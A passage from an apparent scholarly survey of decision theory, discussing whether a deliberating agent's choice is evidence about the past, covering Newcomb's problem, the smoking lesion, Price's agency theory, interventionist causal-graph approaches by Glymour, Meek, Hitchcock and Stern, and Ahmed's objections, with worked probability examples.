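The result for Newcomb's problem depends on the predictor. If he studies people's characters, he will do no better than chance at predicting a random device. The agent's credence that she will find the million is then the same for both options, and she should take both boxes. If he can also foresee what the device will choose, nearly everyone it assigns to take one box will find the million. The correlation then passes the test, and Price recommends taking one box. Price adds that the contents of the box then depend causally on the choice, even though the predictor filled it earlier.

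Price interprets Ramsey as saying that free actions are independent of everything except their effects. He allows an effect to come before its cause, so he doesn't think that every choice is independent of the past. His reading makes independence hard to violate, because a background state contains only what the choice can't influence, and on Price's account the agent influences anything that remains correlated with her choice from her own point of view. If the million remains correlated in this way, it isn't part of a background state. The two rules then agree by definition. The substantive question is which correlations remain, and the first step is supposed to answer it.

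Price considers three ways to defend the claim that a deliberating agent's choice is independent of the past. The first is to say that regarding one's actions as uncaused is just part of being a free agent, or, as Christopher Hitchcock suggested, that this view of them is a useful fiction. But this only asserts what we wanted to establish. The second is the tickle defence, which Price thinks is promising, although it has to deal with each correlation separately. The third, which he prefers, adapts a point that Michael Dummett made in 1964 about affecting the past.

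Suppose an agent thinks that ringing a bell today would cause rain yesterday. If she can first find out whether it rained, she can choose to ring the bell only if it stayed dry, which would break the connection. Philosophers call this "bilking". She can coherently believe in the connection only if she thinks she can't find out about the rain before deciding. Price applies the same reasoning to the causes of choices. If an agent knew of some earlier fact that was supposed to make her smoke, she could abstain anyway. He concludes that she can't regard her choice as correlated with anything she might know before she decides.

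The argument is strong when the connection is exact and the agent knows the earlier fact, but weaker when the connection is a statistical correlation. In the lesion population, 100 of the 500 people with the lesion abstain. An agent who learns she has the lesion can also abstain, but that is consistent with 80% of people with the lesion smoking.

The bilking argument is also weaker when the agent could know the fact but doesn't. Suppose Newcomb's predictor leaves a copy of his forecast in a sealed envelope. Only half of the people who open it choose as he predicted, because many of them enjoy proving him wrong, but 99% of those who leave it sealed choose as he predicted, whichever option that was. An agent who has read the forecast should have a credence of 0.5 that she will follow it. But an agent who has left the envelope sealed can't set out to defy a forecast she hasn't read, and the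 record of people like her suggests that her choice is very good evidence of what he predicted. Price could reply that she mustn't apply other people's record to herself while deliberating, but that is close to the first step of his argument, which bilking was supposed to support.

### Supernatural evidence about chance events

Price also argues for his view by comparing causation with chance. In one of his examples, God offers an agent a free bet on a fair coin. She gets $100 if she bets on heads and wins, or $50 if she bets on tails and wins. Satan, who is truthful and has a crystal ball, then tells her that the coin really is fair, but that on the future occasions when she bets, it will land tails about 99% of the time. Her expected winnings depend on which information she uses:

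| | The coin's chances | Satan's information |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | $50 | $1 |
| Bet on tails | $25 | $49.50 |

David Lewis held that our credence in an outcome should normally match the chance we believe it has, a rule he called the Principal Principle. He made an exception for "inadmissible" evidence, such as a crystal ball's report of how a coin will land. So on his view, the agent should use Satan's information and bet on tails.

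Now suppose she may also decline to bet, which is worth nothing. Satan's information covers only the occasions when she bets, so it gives her a credence in heads conditional on betting. Lewis's version of CDT requires unconditional credences. Price thinks the only one available is 0.5, which leads CDT to recommend heads. It would be strange if adding a worthless option changed which bet was better. But if Lewis recommends heads in both games, he ignores inadmissible evidence in the first, and if he recommends tails in both, he departs from CDT in the second. In a 1982 letter to Rabinowicz, Lewis called it "completely unclear what conduct would be rational" in such cases.

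A causal decision theorist has a reply if she accepts act credences. Let q be the agent's credence that she will bet. The agent's unconditional credence in heads is then 0.01q + 0.5(1 − q), or 0.5 − 0.49q. CDT recommends tails when this is below one third, which happens when q is more than about 0.34. Since betting costs nothing, the agent should be nearly certain that she will bet, so CDT recommends tails with or without the extra option. Price's figure of 0.5 is right only if the agent sets aside what she expects to do.

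His second example avoids this reply. An opaque box will contain $1,000,000 if a fair coin lands tails tonight, and nothing if it lands heads. The agent may take that box alone or also take a transparent box containing $1,000. According to Satan, the coin lands tails in 99% of the cases where people take one box and heads in 99% of those where they take both. CDT recommends taking both boxes whatever the agent's act credences are, because she apparently can't affect how a fair coin lands.

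Price challenges this using Ned Hall's view of chance, which compares chance to an expert who is very good at judging what evidence supports. If Satan's information is good evidence, such an expert takes it into account, so the chance of tails given that the agent takes one box is 0.99. The agent can then make tails more likely by taking one box. Since raising the chance of something is normally a way of causing it, Price says that her choice influences the coin. He treats Newcomb's original problem the same way.

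James Joyce argues that anyone who takes one box and wins must admit that she would have had another $1,000 if she had taken both. Price denies this because, if her choice influences the coin, it would probably have landed heads had she taken both boxes. But he doesn't insist on this use of "cause". We could instead say that the choice has no influence and that CDT has exceptions, just as Lewis's principle about chance does. Price thinks we should take one box in either case.

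If evidence can override known chances, causal decision theorists need to explain why it can't also override beliefs about what causes what. But Lewis and Hall agree about how to bet on the coin, and differ only about how to describe its chances. People disagree about what to do in Newcomb's problem, so Price can't appeal there to an answer that everyone already accepts.

### Decisions that make themselves true

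Other philosophers explain an agent's special position by what a decision is. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, Joyce (2007) answers Jeffrey's doubt that people facing Newcomb problems are free to choose by appealing to what he calls evidential autonomy. As Liu and Price quote him, a deliberating agent who thinks she is free "need not" fit her beliefs about what she will do to the evidence she already had. This applies only to acts that she is deliberating about now and that she thinks depend entirely on her decision. It doesn't entitle someone who has just given up smoking to ignore evidence that she will start again next year.

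Joyce took the underlying idea from Velleman's work on epistemic freedom. On Velleman's account, Tamsin was entitled to believe either that she would go to bed or that she would stay up. In the lecture notes *Free Will XV*, Holton states Velleman's definition of an intention more exactly, as an agent's belief that she will do something as a result of having that very belief.

Ismael compares decisions with promises. Since saying "I promise" makes it true, aiming to say something true doesn't help me decide whether to promise. She thinks the same holds when I ask myself what I am going to do, so I have to be guided by something else, such as what I want. In *The Open Universe*, Ismael also argues that a thinker who is part of the world she is trying to predict can't have stable knowledge of its future.

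All three accounts imply that a decision supersedes earlier evidence about what the agent will do. Suppose a woman has ordered coffee on 90 of the last 100 mornings. Before she decides, her record gives the waiter good reason to expect coffee. Once she has decided on tea, her decision is much better evidence than her record, and she created that evidence herself by deciding.

It is less clear when the agent may start to ignore the earlier evidence. Liu and Price imagine a coin with "The result is Heads" written on one side and "The result is Tails" on the other. Whichever message lands face up is true because it landed face up, but we can still have evidence before the toss about how the coin will land. If choices are special, evidential autonomy must apply while the agent is choosing, not only after she has finished. Liu and Price think Joyce's "need not" is too weak for this. On their view,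 someone who is making up her mind has stopped asking what the evidence suggests she will do, so she can neither follow it nor ignore it.

We can also use their coin to test whether something that makes itself true can be a sign of the past. Suppose the coin came from a bag in which half the coins land heads 80% of the time and the other half land heads 20% of the time. If "The result is Heads" lands face up, the message is true, but this result should also raise our credence that the coin belongs to the first group from 0.5 to 0.8. In the same way, a decision to smoke could make itself true and still be evidence of the lesion. Once we know what someone has decided, learning whether she has the lesion may not help us predict any better whether she will smoke, but her decision can still be evidence about whether she has it.

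Price has a different objection to Ismael. In *The practical arrow*, he imagines an angel who sits on a person's shoulder and predicts her behaviour. Its predictions disturb her in ways it can't foresee, so they keep going wrong. But the angel isn't an agent, because it has no preferences about what she does and makes no decisions for her. Price then imagines a mind related to its own body in the same way, which would have unstable knowledge of its own future without controlling anything. He also thinks that Ismael explains why we can affect the future but not why we can't affect the past. His own explanation is that we deliberate before we act, and that deliberation breaks the connections between an act and what came before it but leaves its connections with what follows.

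Fernandes (2016), in *A Deliberative Account of Causation*, adapts this explanation but rejects its appeal to self-fulfilling beliefs. She proposes that one kind of event causes another if and only if deciding on the first for the sake of the second, in what she calls "proper deliberation", would be good evidence that the second occurs. Because deliberation comes before the decision, it undermines the evidence that the decision would otherwise give about the past.

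The usual correlation between a choice and the past may plausibly fail sometimes when the choice is made for an unusual reason. If people from Berlin choose a doughnut because they like it, someone who chooses one in order to have grown up in Berlin has a different reason, and the correlation may not apply to her. Similarly, if the lesion influences people only by making them enjoy smoking, someone who abstains in order to lack the lesion may learn nothing from abstaining about whether she has it. But if the lesion also affected how willing people are to act for such reasons, her choice would still be informative. Newcomb's predictor can foresee unusual reasons as well as ordinary ones, so choosing for a strange reason doesn't remove the correlation between the choice and the prediction.

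### From ignoring a forecast to independence

Evidence is symmetrical in the way Price's argument requires. By Bayes' theorem, P(K|A) equals P(K) exactly when P(A|K) equals P(A), as long as A and K both have credences above zero. So if the lesion is no evidence about whether the agent will smoke, smoking is no evidence that she has the lesion. A philosopher could therefore defend Ramsey's claim by arguing for its converse, that no past event is evidence for an agent about what she is now choosing to do.

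In the last chapter of *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Ahmed examines the arguments for Ramsey's claim, which he calls the Ramsey Thesis, and discusses a Converse Ramsey Thesis. These arguments matter to him because he favours taking one box, and EDT would recommend taking both if the choice were independent of the million. So someone who takes one box on evidential grounds has to show either that the arguments for independence fail or that they don't apply to Newcomb's predictor.

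Evidential autonomy is the easiest of them to answer, because it is weaker than the converse claim. Suppose a psychologist tells an agent that 90% of people with her personality take both boxes. If she relies on this forecast, her act credence for taking both is 0.9. She may instead ignore it and regard the two options as equally likely. In either case she still believes that Newcomb's predictor is right 99% of the time about people who choose each option. Her credences are then:

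| | Relies on the forecast | Ignores the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box, million there | 0.099 | 0.495 |
| Takes one box, box empty | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Takes both, million there | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| Takes both, box empty | 0.891 | 0.495 |
| P(million) | 0.108 | 0.5 |
| P(million\|one box) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| P(million\|two boxes) | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Ignoring the forecast changes her act credences and her unconditional credence in the million, but not the conditional credences that EDT uses. Taking one box still has an expected value of $990,000, and taking both, $11,000. In the right-hand column, her credence that she takes one box is 0.5, but 0.99 conditional on the million being there. So she still treats a past event as evidence about what she will do, even though she ignores the forecast.

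Joyce needs this combination to be possible. He writes that an agent can create evidence that "outweighs any antecedent correlations between acts and states", and concludes that Newcomb problems are genuine counterexamples to EDT. If this evidence removed the correlation between her choice and the million, EDT would recommend two boxes and Newcomb's problem would no longer be a counterexample. So Joyce's conclusion follows only if the evidence outweighs what the correlation suggests about her act but leaves the correlation itself in place. Price instead thinks the same idea helps EDT, because it entitles the agent to ignore correlations that don't reflect her influence. The example supports Joyce, because its agent can ignore the forecast without changing what EDT recommends.

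Someone defending independence could say that the agent should also ignore forecasts she merely supposes to be true. Her credence in each act would then stay at 0.5 when she supposes that the million is there. If P(million) is also 0.5, each of the four combinations in the table would have a credence of 0.25. But she would then have to think that the predictor has only a 50% chance of being right about her. The fact that her decisions make themselves true gives her no reason to believe this about his skill, so she would need some other reason to exempt herself from his record.

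Price prefers to say that someone deliberating has no credences about her present options (the crowding-out thesis). This raises another difficulty for his account, because P(A) and P(A|K) then have no values and she can't use Bayes' theorem to show that P(K|A) equals P(K). If conditional credence is primitive, as Ramsey thought, her choice can still be evidence about the million.

Price can still appeal to his account of causation, which counts a correlation as causal if it persists despite everything distinctive about deliberation. EDT and CDT therefore still agree. But this doesn't help anyone hoping to use Ramsey's claim to defend taking both boxes, because if the predictor still succeeds when the agent chooses freely, Price advises taking only one.

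## Choices modelled as interventions in a causal graph

Price tests whether a correlation matters to an agent by asking whether it would still hold if a random device chose for her. Controlled experiments use the same idea. In an example from the blog post *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*, people who take a certain substance are less likely to get some disease, but only because they also tend to exercise more, so taking the substance is evidence of exercising. In an experiment where researchers decide who takes it, taking it is no longer evidence of exercising, because their decision is unrelated to who exercises. Their decision is an intervention because it comes from outside the causal model.

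If an agent could regard her own choice as an intervention, she might be entitled to ignore the evidence it would otherwise provide. She wouldn't need to know her desires as well as Eells required, or to accept Ramsey's view that present choices are never signs of the past. But she would need a reason to think that a choice with no causes in the model is independent of everything it doesn't affect, and the theory of causal graphs provides one.

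### Common causes and common effects

A causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly causes. The smoking case looks like this:

smoking ← lesion → cancer

The lesion is a common cause of smoking and cancer. A common cause screens off its effects from each other. If we already know how hot a day was, for example, we learn nothing more about sunscreen sales from ice cream sales.

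Learning about a common effect can create a correlation between its causes. Stern imagines that Fiona eats lunch and dinner at restaurants with different suppliers. Learning whether her lunch was contaminated normally gives her no evidence about her dinner. But if she gets food poisoning and then learns that the lunch was safe, she should become more confident that the dinner caused it.

The Causal Markov Condition turns these observations into a general rule. It implies that two variables in a graph are independent unless one causes the other, they have a common cause, or we have learned something about a common effect of both. The causes can be direct or indirect. The graph must include any common causes of the variables in it. The condition rules out some correlations but doesn't guarantee any, so variables with a common cause may still be independent.

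### Conditioning on an intervention

In 1994, Clark Glymour, who helped to develop causal graphs, and his student Christopher Meek applied the condition to decision theory in *Conditioning and Intervening*. They add a variable for the agent's intervention, which can make her smoke or abstain whatever else is true of her:

intervention → smoking ← lesion → cancer

The intervention has no causes, and it does not affect the lesion. Both affect whether the agent smokes, but she has not yet learned whether she will. The Markov condition therefore implies that her intervention is independent of both the lesion and cancer.

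In the earlier population, where half the people have the lesion, the agent's credence that she has it is 0.8 given that she smokes, but only 0.5 given that she intervenes to smoke. If she uses 0.5 in EDT's formula, EDT recommends the same option as CDT, as it always does when options are evidentially independent of background states.

Glymour and Meek conclude that much of the dispute between causal and evidential decision theorists is misplaced. Both sides can accept EDT's formula if they recognise that they are putting different events into it. Stern's *Decision and Intervention* quotes a passage according to which the two sides share their normative principles but disagree about what happens when someone decides. Causal decision theorists think that an intervention occurs, and evidential decision theorists think that none does.

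This would be a welcome result for anyone who thinks both sides are partly right. The philosopher David Papineau has argued that EDT's advice to do whatever makes the results you want most probable hardly needs justification. If Glymour and Meek are right, someone can agree with him and still take both boxes.

Their proposal is easy to confuse with a method of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who writes P(K|do(A)) for the probability of K when we set A from outside. To calculate it, we write the probability of a combination of facts as the product of each variable's probability given its direct causes, then leave out the factor for the variable we set. The probability that someone has the lesion and smokes is P(lesion) × P(smokes|lesion), or 0.5 × 0.8. If we leave out the second factor, we get P(lesion|do(smokes)) = 0.5.

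The number is the same, but it comes from an altered model, and nobody needs to think that an intervention might really happen. Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, points out that P(K|do(A)) is not a true conditional probability, so someone who uses it to evaluate options is not using EDT. He thinks Glymour and Meek's version has the same problem, because they treat "no intervention" as what actually happens, which gives every intervention a probability of zero. To keep EDT's formula, the agent must condition on an intervention to which she gives positive credence. Huber, in *Intervening is Conditioning*, argues that we can regard probabilities after an intervention as conditional probabilities of a certain kind, so the contrast may be less sharp than Stern suggests. But the agent still has to decide whether the event she is conditioning on is something she might actually do.

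### When the agent already knows an effect of her choice

The Markov condition makes an intervention independent of the lesion only if the agent has no information about anything the intervention affects. In *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, Hitchcock (2015) extends Glymour and Meek's approach to "exotic" situations where the agent has such information, perhaps from a crystal ball or a time traveller.

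Stern illustrates Hitchcock's method with an oracle who tells an agent that her lungs will blacken. In this example, smoking causes cancer, but only by blackening the lungs. Under this method, the agent first supposes that she intervenes to smoke or to abstain, and then takes account of what the oracle told her. Her lungs will blacken in either case, so smoking gives her no further reason to expect cancer, and she may as well smoke if she enjoys it.

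The method fails when something else also causes the effect she knows about. In Stern's birthweight case, an oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Smoking during pregnancy can make a baby underweight, and so can a genetic condition that is much more dangerous. She would find smoking slightly unpleasant. Suppose that 10% of babies have the condition and that all of these are underweight. Of the other babies, 30% are underweight if the mother smokes and 10% if she doesn't. If 1,000 women intervene to smoke and 1,000 intervene to abstain, we would expect:

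| | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Underweight, with the condition | 100 | 100 |
| Underweight, without the condition | 270 | 90 |
| Not underweight | 630 | 810 |

Before she hears from the oracle, her credence that the baby has the condition is 10% whatever she does. Afterwards, only the first two rows matter, and the probability of the condition is 100/370, or 27%, if she intervenes to smoke and 100/190, or 53%, if she intervenes to abstain. If the condition has a disutility of 100 and smoking has a disutility of 1, EDT values smoking at about −28 and abstaining at about −53. So EDT recommends smoking, though smoking can't change the baby's genes and CDT recommends abstaining. The baby's weight, like Fiona's food poisoning, is a common effect, in this case of her intervention and the condition.

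Stern's first remedy changed how the woman uses the oracle's information. When she evaluates her options, she should suppose that an intervention makes the baby underweight, so that neither smoking nor the genetic condition is responsible. Her credence in the condition then returns to 10% for both options. Smoking is worth −11 and abstaining −10, so she abstains.

This makes the two rules agree, but it requires her to set aside much of what she knows. In another of Stern's cases, due to Nevin Climenhaga, a burglar will pick one of the 1,000 houses in a neighbourhood at random and break down its door if necessary. An agent sees in an infallible crystal ball that her front door will be down tomorrow morning. If she kicks it down herself, her credence that she will lose her belongings falls to 1 in 1,000. If she leaves it alone, the burglar is by far the most likely explanation of what she saw.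 Under Stern's remedy, she should decide as if the risk were 1 in 1,000 either way. He thinks only that she needn't consider, while deciding, possibilities in which her choice is connected with something she already knows, not that she should believe the risk is the same either way.

Stern thinks a similar problem can arise without an oracle, when someone relies on a simplified statistical model. Suppose a medical test shows that a patient's lungs are already black, but the best available model includes only whether lungs will be black later, so she has to represent a fact about the present as information about the future. If she simply conditions on it, she may give herself a false reason not to smoke. Treating the state of her lungs as the result of an intervention is accurate in this case, because nothing she does now will make them black.

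### When the agent is unsure of the chances

The other gap in Glymour and Meek's argument doesn't depend on information about the future. In Stern's example, two meteorologists forecast the weather in New Orleans and the air quality in Shanghai on a day several weeks away. One is pessimistic and gives rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai a chance of 0.8 each. The other is optimistic and gives each a chance of 0.4. Both treat the two events as independent. The agent is sure that one of the meteorologists has the chances right but has no idea which. The agent is also sure that neither event affects the other and that they have no common cause.

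To begin with, her credence in bad air is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, and her credence in rain is the same. When the day comes, she looks out of her window in New Orleans and sees rain. The pessimist thought this twice as likely as the optimist did, so her credence that the pessimist is right should rise to

0.5 × 0.8 / 0.6 = 2/3.

Her credence in bad air is now 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4, or about 0.67. Rain in New Orleans has given her evidence about the air in Shanghai, even though she is certain the two have no causal connection.

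The agent's uncertainty about who is right connects the two events in her mind. Stern argues that this doesn't depend on a hidden connection, such as a distant common cause of the two kinds of weather, because the calculation would be the same if we replaced the air quality with anything else, such as whether a European team wins the next World Cup. The Markov condition may be true of objective chances, but it doesn't directly constrain credences, which are what EDT uses.

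A choice can be evidence about the lesion even when it is an intervention. *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* has an example that we can adapt to the lesion. Suppose the agent has credence 0.5 in each of two hypotheses. On the first, the chance that she has the lesion is 0.9, and so is the chance that she will intervene to smoke. On the second, both chances are 0.1. On each hypothesis, her intervention is independent of the lesion. But intervening to smoke is evidence for the first hypothesis, so her credence that she has the lesion is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 conditional on intervening to smoke, and 0.18 conditional on intervening to abstain. If smoking adds 1 to her utility and the lesion subtracts 100, EDT assigns an expected utility of −81 to smoking and −18 to abstaining. It therefore recommends abstaining, even though she is certain that her choice is an intervention.

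*Interventionist decision theory* (Stern 2017) adopts a variant of David Lewis's version of CDT to deal with this problem. The agent calculates the value of each option within each causal hypothesis, then averages the results, weighting them by her unconditional credences in the hypotheses. In the example, smoking is worth 0.5 × (1 − 90) + 0.5 × (1 − 10) = −49 and abstaining is worth −50, so she smokes.

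This gives the right answer according to CDT, but it abandons EDT's formula, which made the original proposal interesting. The blog post adds that it may also make interventions unnecessary. If "the million is there" and "the box is empty" count as two of the causal hypotheses, averaging over them already favours taking both boxes, whether or not the agent is intervening.

Zhang, Seidenfeld and Liu (2019), in *Subjective causal networks and indeterminate suppositional credences*, suggest representing an agent who is uncertain about the chances by a set of probability functions instead of averaging them into one. The agent with the two forecasts would have one function on which bad air has a probability of 0.8 and another on which it has a probability of 0.4. Rain and bad air are independent on each function, so the Markov condition can still apply to her beliefs. In the lesion example, smoking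 has a higher expected utility than not smoking on both functions, −89 against −90 on one and −9 against −10 on the other.

However, each function also gives bad air the same probability after she sees the rain as before, so the set alone doesn't show that the pessimist now looks more credible. Stern argues that when an agent has an opinion about which hypothesis is more likely, averaging is a reasonable way to take account of it. If she is equally confident that a coin is fair and that it has two heads, a credence of 0.75 in heads is clearly permissible. He adds that even philosophers who allow indeterminate credences nearly all agree that she should average here. Zhang, Seidenfeld and Liu acknowledge in a footnote that ignoring her opinion would be unreasonable. They suggest that her credences might consist of the set together with her opinion about its members, but leave the question open.

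### Fixing the chances of choices

In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern tries to fill both gaps while keeping EDT's formula. He observes that averaging sometimes preserves independence. Suppose both meteorologists gave rain a chance of 0.5 but still disagreed about bad air. Rain would then be no evidence about which of them was right, and the agent's credence in bad air would remain at 0.6.

The proof is short. Suppose the agent has several hypotheses about the chances. Let wᵢ be her credence in hypothesis i, and let pᵢ be the chance of a background state K on that hypothesis. Suppose that every hypothesis gives option A the same chance, c, and that A and K are independent on each one. Then the chance of both on hypothesis i is c × pᵢ, and her credence in both is

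P(A and K) = Σ wᵢ × c × pᵢ = c × Σ wᵢ × pᵢ = P(A) × P(K).

If c is above zero, dividing by P(A) gives P(K|A) = P(K). So if the chance of each option is the same on every hypothesis, intervening to smoke is no evidence for any of them. In the lesion example, suppose both hypotheses gave a 0.5 chance that she would intervene to smoke. Her credence in the lesion would then be 0.5 conditional on either option, and EDT would recommend smoking.

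The proof needs both of its conditions. In the earlier population, exactly half of all people smoke, but smoking is still a sign of the lesion, because the two aren't independent under the only hypothesis. Assuming that choices are interventions gives independence within each hypothesis, and a constraint on chances preserves it when the agent averages over the hypotheses. Stern proposes two such constraints.

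The first is Chance Transparency, which holds that someone makes a genuine choice only if she is certain of the chance that she will take each option. The chance can be 0.5 or 0.9, but her certainty makes it the same on every hypothesis she takes seriously. Stern connects this with a view several philosophers of action have defended, that we know what we are intentionally doing without having to observe ourselves.

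Under the second condition, Chance Indifference, a choice is genuine only if all of its options have the same chance, which is 0.5 each when there are two. Stern reasons that if the chances inclined someone towards one option, the choice wouldn't be fully hers. An agent who believes that her choice meets this condition also knows the chances, so she satisfies Transparency.

Transparency is enough for ordinary choices but not for the pregnant woman's. In the table, 370 of the 560 women with underweight babies intervened to smoke. If her chance of smoking was 0.5 before the oracle's report, the report raises it to about 0.66. She can know this, so her choice is still transparent, but smoking is still evidence that the baby doesn't have the condition.

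Under Chance Indifference, the rise to 0.66 means that she has no genuine choice if the baby's weight depends on what she does. Stern uses this to support his earlier remedy, which is that she should consider only the possibilities in which the baby is underweight for reasons unconnected with her choice, because she has a genuine choice only in those. Gallow has applied the remedy to cases where the agent is certain that the effect she knows about results from what she is now choosing. Stern replies that such an agent has no genuine choice, so it doesn't matter what she does. This seems hard to accept, because a woman who hears that smoking will make her baby underweight can still wonder whether to smoke, and telling her that nothing she does could be irrational wouldn't help her.

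Chance Indifference is also hard to believe about ordinary choices. A parent who sees a child run towards a road is almost certain to grab the child, and this doesn't seem to make the act any less the parent's own. Chance Indifference also makes the chances depend on how we count the options. It implies that a diner choosing between fish and steak has a 0.5 chance of choosing fish. If the menu lists the steak cooked in three ways, and these count as separate options, the chance of fish drops to 0.25. It is unclear why her freedom should require the chance of fish to depend on how the menu lists the steak.

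Transparency allows the parent and the diner to have genuine choices, but people are often unsure how likely they are to do something. Both constraints also imply that a deliberating agent has definite act credences, since on Stern's account she should match her credence to any chance she is sure of. Levi and Spohn would reject them for that reason. Chance Indifference also conflicts with Joyce's view that, as an agent deliberates, she becomes more confident that she will take the better option.

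Stern doesn't insist that either constraint is true. He allows that Chance Indifference may be naive, and says that anyone who rejects it might have the start of a new argument against CDT's recommendations. He shows only that EDT's formula gives CDT's recommendations if genuine choices are interventions and their chances are fixed in the right way.

### Whether the agent is intervening

Even if we accept one of the constraints, the agent facing Newcomb's problem has good reason to doubt that her choice is an intervention. An intervention would be independent of the prediction, but the predictor has a record of accurate predictions, and she has no reason to think she is an exception. Stern accepts that someone in her position should be confident that she is not intervening.

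The blog post describes two ways an intervention might be unavailable to the agent. In the first, her dispositions fully determine what she does, and the predictor makes occasional mistakes only because he has imperfect information about them. There is then no room for an intervention, but she still has a decision to make, as a robot might. In the second, random electromagnetic fluctuations in her muscles sometimes make her reach for one box. These fluctuations count as interventions in the technical sense, since they are independent of the prediction. But she doesn't control them, and it would be strange for her to evaluate taking one box by supposing that a muscle spasm makes her do it.

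Stern offers a reply for interventionists who take both boxes. They can agree that the agent is probably not intervening, and conclude that she is probably not making a genuine choice. Since norms of rational choice apply only to genuine choices, she should choose only for the case in which she is intervening. In that case, her choice is independent of the prediction, and taking both boxes is better.

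This isn't how an agent normally treats a possibility that she takes seriously. Normally, she would average over the two cases according to how likely she thinks each is. Let q be her credence that she is intervening, and suppose that it is the same whichever option she supposes she takes. If she is intervening, her credence in the million is some number p for either option. If she isn't, the predictor's usual record applies. Then

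P(million|one box) = qp + 0.99(1 − q)

P(million|two boxes) = qp + 0.01(1 − q).

The difference between them is 0.98(1 − q), and EDT favours one box when this is more than 0.001. This happens whenever 1 − q is greater than 1/980, or q is less than 979/980, which is about 0.999. The value of p makes no difference to the threshold. If p is 0.5, the options are worth:

| Credence that she is intervening | V(one box) | V(two boxes) |
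|---|---|---|
| 0 | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| 0.5 | $745,000 | $256,000 |
| 0.9 | $549,000 | $452,000 |
| 0.99 | $504,900 | $496,100 |
| 1 | $500,000 | $501,000 |

So even an agent who is 99% sure that she is intervening should take one box under EDT, if she averages over the case where she is intervening and the case where she is not. The interventionist needs her to ignore the second case completely, although in Newcomb's problem she thinks it is the more likely one.

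It can be reasonable to ignore a possibility when making a decision, and EDT doesn't need a special rule to allow this. Suppose someone is deciding whether to take an umbrella, which will make no difference if she stays indoors. As long as taking it isn't evidence about whether she will stay in, that possibility adds the same amount to the value of each option, so she can ignore it without changing the comparison. In Newcomb's problem, the possibility that the agent isn't intervening does affect the comparison, because taking one box is worth far more than taking two if she isn't.

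The interventionist could say that this difference doesn't matter, because nothing the agent does will change what is in the box. That is a good reason to ignore the difference if CDT is correct, but EDT's defenders reject the principle it relies on. The argument would then return to the dispute about norms, which Glymour and Meek hoped to replace with one about the nature of choice.

Or the interventionist could rely only on the claim that interventions are the only genuine choices. Then the advice to take both boxes applies to very few of the people offered them. Most of those who take one box and leave with the million have done nothing irrational, because on this view they didn't choose. An agent who expects to be like them could accept this use of the word "choice" and still want to know which boxes to take, since she will keep whatever money is in the boxes she takes, whether or not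 she was intervening.

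## The objection that the assumption discards evidence the agent has

Critics of evidential independence argue that the assumption simply fails to use evidence the agent has. When she expects to get as much money as people like her usually get, she treats the predictor's record as evidence about herself. The assumption requires her to stop doing this while she chooses, when the record is most useful to her.

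Ahmed makes this objection in the last chapter of his book. He states the Ramsey Thesis as the claim that a rational deliberating agent must take the acts he is considering to be "evidentially irrelevant to anything then in his past". The thesis belongs to a wider view Ahmed calls evidential dualism, which separates an agent's perspective on his own acts from an observer's. In *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective* (2018), he describes the idea he opposes as one on which connections that observers can see are "either irrelevant or invisible" to the agent.

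If the Ramsey Thesis is true, a deliberating agent doesn't see the correlation, because her credence in the million is the same whichever option she supposes she takes. A causal decision theorist like Stalnaker sees the correlation but thinks it has no bearing on what she should do. Ahmed rejects both positions. In a 2013 talk, *Causal Decision Theory and the agent's perspective*, he adds that separating the two perspectives does practical harm by leading people to make inconsistent choices at different times.

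In his review of the book, the philosopher Paul Weirich calls the chapter's objections "naturalistic". A naturalist regards a choice as a natural event like any other. If a choice is evidence about the past for everyone else, we need to explain why it isn't evidence for the person who makes it.

### A bystander with the same evidence

Suppose a friend is watching an agent who faces Newcomb's problem, and he knows everything she knows. This includes how often the predictor has been right about people who chose each option, what she is like, and which arguments she has considered so far. His credence that the million is there is 0.99 if she takes one box and 0.01 if she takes both. If she accepts evidential independence, her credence is the same in either case, say 0.5, even though she has no evidence that he lacks.

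She might mention her desires. But if knowing about a desire removes the correlation, as in the tickle defence, telling her friend about the desire removes the correlation for him too. They will then agree, and her perspective will not be special. She can't mention her decision, because she hasn't made one. She might point out that she is free to take either one box or two, but he can accept this and add that the same was true of everybody else who faced the predictor.

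This last answer is hard to rebut. Everyone in the predictor's record deliberated and chose from the first-person point of view. If taking that point of view broke the correlation, the predictor would not have such a good record. To measure how much accuracy the agent gives up, we can square the difference between each credence and the truth, counting the truth as 1 if the million is there and 0 if it isn't. Over the whole record, people who used the friend's credences would have an average error of 0.0099, compared with 0.25 for people who always used 0.5.

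Price's better answer is that the agent knows why she would be acting. Dohrn's *Egan and Agents* sets out a version from Price's 1986 and 1991 papers, about a chocolate lover called Coco. Eating chocolate doesn't cause migraines, but the state that precedes a migraine makes people eat chocolate. Coco would refuse chocolate only to avoid a sign that a migraine is coming, so figures that include many people who never wanted any may not apply to him. Price appeals to the principle that we should use all the relevant evidence we have. On his account, Coco isn't ignoring evidence, because he is considering his reason for refusing, which the general figures leave out. He has no idea how likely the pre-migraine state is among people who refuse for that reason, so he should set the matter aside and enjoy the chocolate.

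This is a fair warning against applying general statistics to an unusual case, but a friend who knows Coco's reason should be just as wary of the statistics, so it doesn't support treating agents and observers differently. It also doesn't establish independence, because if Coco doesn't know how common the state is among people who refuse for his reason, he doesn't know that it is equally common among people who eat chocolate. Dohrn also notes that the argument doesn't apply to Newcomb's problem. Everyone who takes one box can be expected to do it for the good news, so the agent's reason doesn't distinguish her from the others.

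### A correlation that returns after the choice

The bystander compares two people. We can make a similar comparison between one person's credences at different times. Suppose that an agent trusts the predictor's record except while she is deliberating:

| | Before deliberating | While deliberating | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence in the million given one box | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Credence in the million given two boxes | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

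The standard rule for changing credences, conditionalisation, says that when someone learns E, her new credence in K given A should equal her old credence in K given both A and E. When the agent starts to deliberate, she learns only that she is deliberating. She already believed that the predictor is right about 99% of those who deliberate and then take one box, so her credence that it predicted correctly, given that she takes one box, should stay at 0.99.

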